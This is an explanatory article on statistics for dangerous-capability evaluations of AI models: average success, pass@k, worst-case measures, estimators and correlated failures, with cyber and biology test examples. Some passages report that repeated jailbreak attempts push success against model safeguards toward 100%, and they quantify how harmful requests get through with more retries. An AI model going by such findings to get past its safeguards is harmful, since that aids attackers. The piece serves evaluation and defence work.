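# Average and tail-focused measures of AI performance on dangerous tasks

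## What does an average success rate leave out?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI system can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice produce a pathogen. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests before a model's release. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gave an early list of abilities to test for, including cyber-offence, deception, building new AI systems and escaping from the computer the system runs on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists many of the same abilities, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge.

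In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) start designing a test from the decision its result will inform. They then write down a threat model (who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources), identify the ability that would make a critical difference to such a person, and set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. Their example is software developers at a power station or similar site who turn against it. These people can already program and know the site, so the ability worth testing is "lateral movement", which means getting from one machine inside a network to the others. Gekker and colleagues suggest setting the danger level at a system that can write code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time.

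Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which testers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a vulnerable computer system and the AI model has to find and submit it. The model works as an agent. It issues a command, reads the output, and repeats this until it submits the flag or reaches a limit on steps or on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. One such try, from a fresh start to success or a limit, is called an attempt, or run. Biological tests more often consist of questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model from Meta, uses sets of questions on biological knowledge and experimental design, and pools each model's results over repeated runs.

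### Why the same model both passes and fails

Testers need repeated runs because a language model's output varies from run to run. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this draw is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should make every run identical.

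Setting a model's temperature to zero does not guarantee the same results on every run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three openly downloadable models on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times in each configuration, for a total of 60,000 runs. At temperature zero, the share of tasks that one model, DeepSWE-preview, solved still varied between runs, from 18.2% to 21.4%. The causes include rounding in the arithmetic, how processors divide the work, and how servers group requests. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens. Since each new token depends on everything before it, a small early difference can lead to a different approach to the problem.

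Newer and much stronger models also vary from one attempt to the next. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing work, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time on a single attempt. Over eight attempts, it passed 87% of the tasks at least once and 44% every time, so on 43% of the tasks it passed on some attempts and failed on others.

### How many results become one number

Testers calculate the average success rate, which many papers call pass@1, in two steps. For each task, they divide the number of successes by the number of attempts. This estimates the task's success probability, which is the chance that one attempt succeeds for a fixed model, set-up and budget. They then take the mean of these estimates over all the tasks.

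AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, averaged over five runs. A model could get that score by always solving 73% of the tasks and never solving the others, or by solving every task about 73% of the time. Results for each task would distinguish these two cases.

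An average success rate combines three kinds of variation. One is random variation between attempts at the same task. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, accounts for this variation and can be far higher than the single-attempt rate. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards often fail when tried once, but their success rate can rise to nearly 100% with repeated attempts.

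Results also vary between tasks. A system may fail at most of a test but excel at one kind of task, and its average then depends heavily on how many tasks of that kind the testers included. Two measures summarise the dangerous end of this spread. The worst case is the most dangerous single result over a stated set of tasks, prompts or set-ups. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of loss, is the mean within the worst stated fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Testers can report only the worst result they found, which the *Singapore Consensus* treats as a lower bound on the harm a model could do.

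The last kind of variation is between the millions of different queries that people send a model once it is in public use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Suppose a model gives out dangerous instructions once in a million queries on average. A test of a thousand queries would almost certainly find no cases, but a billion queries would produce about a thousand. Jones and colleagues also sampled repeatedly from individual queries to estimate each one's probability of producing the unwanted output, and found many with a small but nonzero probability, below 1%. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. This matters because a person who finds one of them can reuse it or share it. Neither pass@k for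 one task nor the worst result in a small test captures this risk. Measuring it requires methods that forecast the extreme end of the distribution from a modest sample.

### Two systems with the same average

Two systems with the same average success rate can differ greatly in which tasks they solve and how reliably they solve them. In a hypothetical test of 100 dangerous tasks, System A always solves the same 10 and never solves the other 90. System B has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt, independent of earlier attempts. Both systems have an average success rate of 10%.

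One pass through the test will not reliably separate A from B, because A solves 10 tasks and B solves about 10, give or take three. If each system tries every task 20 times, A still solves 10 tasks. B fails a given task all 20 times with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.122, so it solves that task at least once with probability 0.878, and solves about 88 of the 100 tasks at least once.

| Attempts per task | A: solved at least once | B: solved at least once | A: solved every time | B: solved every time |
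|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 41 | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 88 | 10 | fewer than 1 |

*Expected number of tasks, out of 100.*

For someone who can keep trying, B is much more dangerous because it puts nearly the whole list within reach. For someone who gets a single try and wants one of A's ten tasks, A is more dangerous because it is certain to succeed and B would probably fail. A is also more dangerous by the worst case and CVaR, if one applies them to the success probabilities of the tasks. Its most dangerous tenth of tasks has a mean success probability of 100%, against 10% for B. The choice of summary therefore depends partly on which attacker one is worried about.

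Real systems fall between these two extremes, though some pairs come fairly close. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI agents 25 harmless banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. Two of the models rank differently depending on whether one counts tasks solved at least once or tasks solved on every attempt. A Gemini model from Google solved 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts, while an Opus model from Anthropic solved 17 at least once and 6 on all eight.

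The same gap appears on dangerous tasks. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 11 long, multi-stage cyberattack scenarios. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports an average success rate of 28%, yet the model solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once. For a later OpenAI model, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average of 59%, with 9 of 10 scenarios solved at least once. More attempts can raise an "at least once" count but not lower it, and neither report gives the number of attempts per scenario, so these counts are hard to compare with those from other testers.

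When a system succeeds every time, its mean success rate and pass@k are the same. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken through its hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the older. The two measures differ on tasks that a model can do only some of the time, which are usually at the edge of its ability.

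### When success is the bad outcome

Most terms for repeated attempts come from tests of useful work, where success is good and the worst case is failure. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore call pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, an optimistic bound on what a model can do. Their pessimistic bound is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which measures reliability. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A company that wants its software repaired would worry about the 15.5%, but if the tasks were break-ins, the 52.9% would be the alarming figure.

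For a dangerous task, success means the system completes it, so the worrying results are in the high tail. Some safety tests are scored the other way, so a high score is good. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), which gives agents ordinary requests with a hidden hazard, a system passes a task only if none of its five attempts crosses a safety boundary. Subtracting the score from one gives the share of tasks with at least one violation in five attempts, which is pass@5 with a violation counted as the "success".

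### When a rare success is enough

A system that succeeds rarely but repeatably may be the dangerous one, even when its average is low. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* makes this argument about cyberattacks, where an attacker often needs to succeed only once. Repeatability matters because it lets an attacker succeed by trying more times. System A also has a low average, but on 90 of its tasks, more attempts would not help.

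The wording of developers' own safety policies gives this view some support. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that these policies share capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new protections. OpenAI defines its "Critical" cyber threshold partly by whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, and the definition includes no success rate. One success in fifty attempts is some evidence that a model "can" do a task, and an average of 2% is an odd way to express that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates a model's capabilities, what it can do, from its propensities, how it tends to behave. Frequency is what we want to know about a propensity, but it is only partial evidence about a capability.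 How much it matters for a capability depends on what the person using the model can do with the failures.

That depends on three conditions, the first being that attackers can afford to retry. Irregular observes that if an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker can expect to spend about $100 per success, which many could afford. At $10,000 an attempt, each success would cost about $1 million, which most of them could not.

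The attacker also has to be able to try again after a failure. A failed cyberattack can leave the target unchanged and the way in still open, and an attacker with many possible targets can move to the next. Irregular contrasts this with a skilled group going after one sensitive system, where a single failure may alert the defenders or close the route for good. The usual tests are poor evidence on this point. AISI notes that its earlier simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Mythos Preview took over one of these networks in 3 of 10 attempts, but a real intruder who failed once might not have been able to try again.

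The person also has to be able to recognise a success. This is usually easy in a break-in, because the attacker either has control of the machine or does not. It can be very hard with instructions for making a chemical or biological agent. Jones and colleagues could pick out the useful answers in their chemical and biological tests because they already knew a correct answer and could search for a keyword from it. A novice with a hundred different recipes, one of them right, could check them only by trying them in a laboratory, where each trial takes time and materials and may be dangerous.

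## How does the chance of at least one success grow with more attempts?

For a single task, the answer comes from the chance that every attempt fails. Suppose each attempt has the same success probability p, and that attempts are independent, so that one outcome has no effect on the next (real attempts do not always behave this way). One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

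pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is close to k times p when that product is small. Ten attempts at p = 0.1% give 0.996%, close to 10 × 0.1% = 1%. The product kp is the expected number of successes. It overstates pass@k because it counts every success in a series of attempts, while pass@k counts only whether there was at least one. The gap widens as kp grows. A hundred attempts at p = 1% give a 63% chance of at least one success, although kp is 100%.

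For small p, a better approximation is 1 − e^(−kp). A 50% chance therefore takes about 0.69/p attempts (0.69 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2), or 69 attempts at p = 1% and 693 at p = 0.1%. A 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts.

| Success probability of one attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | above 99.9% |
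| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

*Chance of at least one success in k independent attempts at one task.*

Dividing a small p by ten multiplies the number of attempts needed for the same chance of at least one success by about ten. If a safeguard cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In Irregular's example, an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, so a success costs $100 on average. An attacker with $100 to spend would have a 37% chance of getting nothing, and would need about $300 for a 95% chance of at least one success.

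### Estimating pass@k from recorded attempts

Testers do not know p, only that c of n attempts at a task succeeded. The most direct way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts and note whether any succeeded, as Kulal and colleagues did in 2019 for programs written from pseudocode. The result for each task is then either 0 or 1, and it can easily change if the testers make another k attempts.

The method that became standard comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a paper from OpenAI. They made more attempts than k, then worked out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contained at least one success. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, there are C(n, k) groups in all, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate is therefore:

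pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times on one simulated network, and three attempts succeeded. The pass@2 estimate is the share of pairs of attempts that contain at least one success. Ten attempts form 45 pairs, of which 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 24/45, or 53.3%. Multiplying probabilities gives the same answer. The first attempt drawn is a failure with probability 7/10 and, if it is, the second is a failure with probability 6/9, so both are failures with probability 46.7%. For groups of five, the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. With hundreds of attempts, the number of possible groups becomes enormous, so the code that Chen and colleagues published multiplies the fractions one at a time.

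This estimator is unbiased: if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, their estimates would average out at the true pass@k. Any group of k attempts chosen before seeing the results, such as the first and the fourth when k = 2, consists of independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This holds for every group, so the expected share of groups with no success is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues reach the same result algebraically, by summing over every possible value of c.

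For Mythos Preview, putting the observed success rate, c/n, straight into the formula for pass@k instead of counting gives 1 − 0.7^2, or 51.0%, rather than 53.3%. This shortcut uses the failure rate of 7/10 for both draws, as if the first attempt were put back before the second was drawn. The same attempt can then be drawn twice, which does not amount to two independent attempts.

The shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose p is 50% and testers make two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time and both succeed another quarter of the time, and in these cases both methods give 0% and 100% respectively. In the remaining half, exactly one attempt succeeds. The estimator of Chen and colleagues then gives 100%, because the only pair contains a success, while the shortcut gives 75%. On average, the estimator gives the correct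 75% and the shortcut gives 62.5%.

The error can be large when successes are rare. With p = 1%, the true pass@100 is 63%, but the shortcut gives 47% on average if testers make 100 attempts and about 60% if they make 500. Chen and colleagues point out that the shortcut is still slightly too low on average even when n is more than five times k, and that a model can seem better simply because it had more attempts. On a dangerous task, the shortcut makes the model look safer than it is. The error is small when n is far larger than k. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives pass@10 as about 0.94 for a task with 50 successes in 200 attempts, which is the shortcut's answer; the unbiased estimator gives 0.948.

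An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one test. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a p anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), and so with a pass@5 anywhere from 29% to over 99%. The estimator also gives 100% whenever fewer than k attempts failed. Mythos Preview failed seven of its ten attempts, so its estimate is 100% for k = 8 to 10, even though eight new attempts could all fail. The estimator gives no estimate for k above n. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem and reported pass@k only up to k = 100.

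### Early results from repeated attempts

Chen and colleagues developed the estimator to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Their test, HumanEval, has 164 short hand-written programming problems, each with automatic checks that run the model's code. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

The best temperature setting depended on the number of attempts, k. For a smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the output more random, which can make a single attempt less reliable, but it also makes a hundred attempts more varied, and only one of them has to work. Testers who tune a model for its average success rate may therefore underestimate what it can do over many attempts.

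*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and coding tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

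Retrying a weak model could also be cheaper than using a strong one. With the same agent software, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite in five attempts per problem for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% in one attempt per problem for $51. These models and prices are long out of date, but the finding matters for safety testing because a persistent attacker may need only a weaker, cheaper model.

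These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if the user could not tell which one. For code, software tests identify the correct attempts. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues had to select answers in other ways, such as taking the most common one or having another model score them. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which these methods selected the right answer barely rose, from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. When an attacker cannot recognise a success, pass@k is an upper limit on what they would achieve, and it can be far above their actual success rate.

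Marking errors also build up over repeated attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had checks that could produce inconsistent results on the same code, though leaving those problems out made little difference to their results. If a marking program wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, even an impossible task will appear to have a pass@100 of 63%. Testers who report pass@k for large k therefore need to check the successes by hand, especially when a task has only one or two.

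### Why a whole test improves more slowly than a single task

A test's pass@k is the average of its tasks' pass@k values. Averaging the success rates first and then applying the formula gives a different and usually much higher number. Three HumanEval problems from Chen and colleagues, which Codex solved on a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, are enough to show the difference.

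| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 90% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| p = 0.17 | 17% | 84.5% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| p = 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| Average of the three | 35.8% | 63.1% | 79.8% | 99.8% |
| One problem with p = 0.358 | 35.8% | 98.8% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

*Chance of at least one success, calculated from the three probabilities.*

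The problem with p = 0.9 contributes most of the average success rate, but it gains almost nothing from further attempts because the first one or two nearly always solve it. After ten attempts, most of the remaining failures come from the problem with p = 0.005. In a larger test, too, the first few attempts solve the easy tasks, so the remaining tasks are harder on average than the original set.

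On the full HumanEval test, too, success grows more slowly than it would if every problem were equally hard. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists Codex at 28.8% for one attempt, 46.8% for ten and 72.3% for 100 (slightly above the 70.2% in Chen and colleagues' summary). If Codex had a 28.8% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would solve 97% of them within ten attempts and practically all within 100. The gap is even wider for Gemma-2B on CodeContests. With a 0.02% chance per attempt on every problem, it would solve about 86% of them within 10,000 attempts, but it solved 7.1%.

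For any average success rate, pass@k is highest when all tasks have the same success probability. If k is at least two, any difference in probability between tasks lowers it. So applying the single-task formula to a test's average success rate gives an upper bound on the test's pass@k.

### When failures fall as a power of k

On any one task, each further attempt multiplies the chance of having failed every time by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. Across a whole test, the share of unsolved tasks falls more slowly, and how much more slowly depends on the hardest tasks. Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of pass@k often fell roughly as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b) for some positive number b. When pass@k is close to 1, its negative logarithm almost equals the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share also falls roughly as a power law, which is much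 slower than exponential decline. With b = 0.5, for example, testers need four times as many attempts each time they want to halve the number of unsolved tasks.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, asked how an exponential decline in failures on every task could produce a power law over the whole test. They first checked for this pattern in 128 mathematics problems from the earlier study and 159 harmful requests that Hughes and colleagues had put to several models repeatedly, with small changes, to get past their safeguards. Failures on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average across problems or requests followed a power law for most of the models.

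Their explanation is a theorem about the density of success probabilities, f(p), which describes how common tasks of each difficulty are. For large k, the share of failures falls as k^(−b) if and only if the density near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). In symbols, if f(p) ≈ A p^(b−1) for small p, then:

1 − pass@k ≈ A Γ(b) k^(−b)

Here A is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The "only if" half needs the mild conditions that the density is well behaved near zero and that no group of tasks has a success probability of exactly zero.

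After k attempts, tasks with a success probability p well above 1/k have almost certainly been solved, and tasks with p well below 1/k almost certainly have not. The share of failures is therefore roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. If the density of p near zero is A p^(b−1), this share is the area under the density from 0 to 1/k, which is (A/b) k^(−b). This estimate has the correct power of k. The exact constant comes from replacing (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp) in the proof, which is nearly the same when p is small, and integrating over p.

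The exponent b is smaller when a test has more tasks that are nearly, but not quite, impossible. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) measured an exponent of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, so ten times as many attempts cut the failures by only a little more than half. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that failures on HumanEval fell more steeply with additional attempts for models trained with more computing power. An exponent measured on an old model may therefore understate how much a new one gains from retrying.

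For harmful requests, the curve that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to OpenAI's GPT-4o implies a success rate of about 2.6% with one attempt per request, 55% with 100 and 79% with 1,000. If every request had the same 2.6% chance, the rate would be 93% at 100 attempts. One model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Its failure rate fell faster because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down.

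Whether a power law appears therefore depends on the model and the set of tasks, and a new test may not show one. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people who design tests choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern. A power law also cannot continue indefinitely on a fixed list of tasks, because with enough attempts only the hardest solvable task is left, and failures then fall exponentially. If some tasks are impossible, pass@k levels off below 100%. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each of 128 school mathematics problems. It failed every attempt on only one problem, and the answer key for that problem turned out to be wrong.

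### What an average of 10% leaves open

The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe a spread of difficulties. It is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two adjustable numbers, α and β. If success probabilities follow Beta(α, β), their mean is α/(α + β), and the exponent b in the power law equals α. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted the results of Brown and colleagues by applying this distribution to failure probabilities, which swaps the two numbers, and found a typical exponent of about 0.35. He also got a good fit by assuming that attempts were not independent, so the shape of the curve alone does not prove that differences between tasks cause it.

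Consider a test on which a model's average success rate is 10%. If every task has p = 0.1, pass@10 is 65% and pass@100 is above 99.9%. Now suppose the success probabilities follow Beta(0.5, 4.5), which has the same mean of 10%. About a third of the tasks then have a success probability above 10%, while 23% have one below 1% and 7% have one below 0.1%. The expected share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is a product of k fractions:

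(4.5/5) × (5.5/6) × (6.5/7) × …

Each fraction is the chance that a task fails again, given that it has failed every time so far. This chance is 90% on the first attempt and 91.7% on the second, and it keeps rising because the tasks that remain are increasingly the hard ones. The chance of success on the next attempt is only 3.3% after ten failures and below 0.5% after 100. The product of the first ten fractions is 0.547, so pass@10 is about 45%, and the product of the first hundred is 0.202, so pass@100 is about 80%.

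| Attempts per task | Every task has p = 0.1 | Beta(0.5, 4.5) | 10% of tasks always solved, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 80% | 10% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 93% | 10% |

*Pass@k for three tests with the same average success rate.*

The last column is System A from the earlier comparison, and the p = 0.1 column is System B. These are the two extremes for an average success rate of 10%, so pass@10 can range from 10% to 65%, and pass@100 from 10% to almost 100%.

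This range matters most to someone who has to succeed at one particular task. An attacker with many possible targets can avoid getting stuck on a hard one. Meir and colleagues compared two ways of using a fixed number of attempts on a set of problems. The first retries each problem until it is solved before moving on, and the second tries every problem once, then keeps cycling through the unsolved ones. They proved that the second method solves at least as many problems on average, whatever the mix of difficulties. On a test of school mathematics, a small Llama model solved 81% of the problems in its first round of the second method, against 34% when it used the same number of attempts to finish one problem at a time.

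If an attacker tries each target only once, the average success rate is enough to calculate the chance of at least one success. For example, if a tenth of attempts on randomly chosen targets succeed, ten attempts on ten different targets chosen this way have about a 65% chance of at least one success, however much difficulty varies between targets. That variation matters once the attacker retries targets after failing.

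Training can also move the average and pass@k in different directions. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026), a study from Meta, used pass@1 to measure accuracy and pass@100 to measure the variety of a model's solutions. Some of its training methods, which put extra weight on discouraging failed attempts, raised pass@1 quickly at first but later reduced pass@100. Calculating pass@k therefore requires the number of attempts and successes for each task, not just the average success rate. Testers can publish these counts alongside the average without running more tests.

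## Do real attempts behave as the formula assumes?

The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that a correct result counts as soon as it exists. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the independence assumption holds for programs that a model writes separately from one prompt. Pass@k is too high for an attacker who can't tell which result is correct or who fails every time for the same reason, and it can be too low for one who learns from each failure.

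### Picking out the attempt that worked

An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, so an agent can test thousands of attempts with little effort and the attacker can keep any that succeed. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) criticises the use of pass@k for agents that operate ordinary software. It argues that on a test that never changes, pass@k equals the success rate of a policy that stores one successful run and replays it, so a high score is poor evidence that the agent is reliable. But an attacker whose targets all share one flaw may only need to store one success and replay it.

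For other tasks, the check itself makes mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out what this does to repeated attempts. Suppose a checker accepts a correct result with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. One attempt then produces a correct, accepted result with probability a = tp, and an accepted result of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If someone makes k attempts and uses one accepted result, chosen at random, the chance that it is correct is:

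(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

Here a/s is the share of accepted results that are correct, and the rest of the formula is the chance that the checker accepts at least one result. More attempts make it nearly certain that the checker accepts something, but they do not change a/s, so the success rate levels off at a/s.

| Share of wrong results accepted | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
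| None | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | above 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 60.9% | 91.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.2% | 43.5% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 6.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

*Chance of ending up with a correct result when p = 1% and the checker accepts every correct result.*

This limit applies to someone who can use only one result. A poor checker still helps someone who can try the accepted results one after another, because those results are more likely to be correct. In the last row of the table, about one accepted result in 11 is correct, compared with one in 100 before checking. Eleven real trials may be easy in a break-in but not feasible in a laboratory.

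The rarer real successes are, the more likely an accepted result is to be false. If a checker accepts every correct result and 1% of wrong ones, about half of the results it accepts are correct when p is 1%, but only 9% are when p is 0.1%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that the more attempts a model needed before a checker accepted its answer to a mathematics problem, the more often human experts judged that answer wrong.

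Repeated attempts help much less when the checker sometimes makes mistakes. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model solved 21% of school mathematics problems on a single attempt. With 32 attempts and a perfect checker to choose among them, it solved 77%. That fell to 53% when 10% of the checker's verdicts were reversed at random, and to 29% when 30% were reversed.

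Asking several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar looked at eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict changed the success rate on these problems by at most 0.3 percentage points, although it raised the rate by as much as 4.8 points on a set of science questions. Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. On HumanEval, the programming test from the Codex paper, the original checks accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

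Laboratory work is much harder to check than code. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Only nine participants completed them in total, so the trial could not have detected a moderate difference. The models are also now well over a year old.

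The trial also shows that an attempt can take considerable time and equipment when the result is physical. To find out whether they had assembled a piece of DNA correctly, participants had to make it, purify it and send it away for sequencing, which took up to a day. Other tasks needed laboratory instruments to measure the outcome. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Participants who used the models first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer.

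### When attempts fail for the same reason

Separate runs of one model share its training, instructions, tools and target. If any of these makes the task impossible, every run fails. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a task is impossible for a model, and that otherwise each attempt has a 20% chance of success. Averaged over both cases, a single attempt has a 10% chance of success. Putting 10% into the formula gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and over 99.9% in a hundred. The correct chance for k attempts is half of 1 − 0.8^k, which is 45% for ten attempts and 50% for a hundred. It never exceeds 50%, however many attempts are made, because there is a 50% chance that the task is impossible.

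Each failure also makes it more likely that the model can't do the task. After ten failures, the chance that it can has dropped from 50% to about 10%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has dropped from 10% to about 2%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Let the success probability p depend on some condition that all the attempts share, and write E for the average over the possible conditions. If attempts are independent once the condition is fixed, then:

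pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^k

pass^k = E[p^k] ≥ (E[p])^k

A shared condition makes "at least one success" less likely than the simple formula implies, and "success every time" more likely. This is because the chance of failing every time, (1 − p)^k, and the chance of succeeding every time, p^k, are both convex in p (their graphs curve upwards) when k is at least two, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average. The formula is exact only if the condition doesn't affect p. Differences in difficulty between tasks lower a test's pass@k for the same reason, with the choice of task as the shared condition.

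The paper suggests comparing the measured pass^k with the average success rate raised to the power k. On the auditing test *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of attempts on average. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the model would pass about 90% of the tasks at least once in two attempts, and 5% of them on all eight attempts. The measured figures were 79% and 44%. The gap is clear evidence that attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, but it doesn't show why. Some tasks may be harder, or a tool may be broken on some of them, and testers have to read the failed runs to find out.

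Switching to a different model does not remove all the shared causes of failure. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the work before it. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions of their failures were unrelated. Individual models completed 38% to 67% of the chains on the first attempt and 60% to 84% at least once in eight attempts, but 19 chains were never completed by any model.

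Iyengar found the same overlap in mathematics. Splitting the attempts between two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, raised the success rate by 1.6 points. If their failures had been independent, it would have risen by 5. Of 500 software bugs that 175 different AI systems had tried to fix, 26 were not fixed by any of them.

The 50% limit in the example holds only while the obstacle stays in place. In a test, the shared obstacle may be a missing tool, too few allowed steps or a refusal that better instructions would avoid, and an attacker could perhaps remove any of these. So a long run of failures is evidence about the testers' set-up as well as the model. It is stronger evidence of a limit in the model's ability if the testers varied the set-up between attempts.

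### Learning from a failed attempt

A person who fails will usually try something else. Suppose an attacker has ten possible methods of getting into a system, only one works, and the attacker cannot tell which. An attacker who picks a method at random each time has a 41% chance of getting in within five attempts and a 65% chance within ten. One who never repeats a failed method has a 50% chance within five attempts and is certain to get in by the tenth. This second attacker's chance of success on the next attempt rises with each failure, from 10% at the start to 100% when one method is left.

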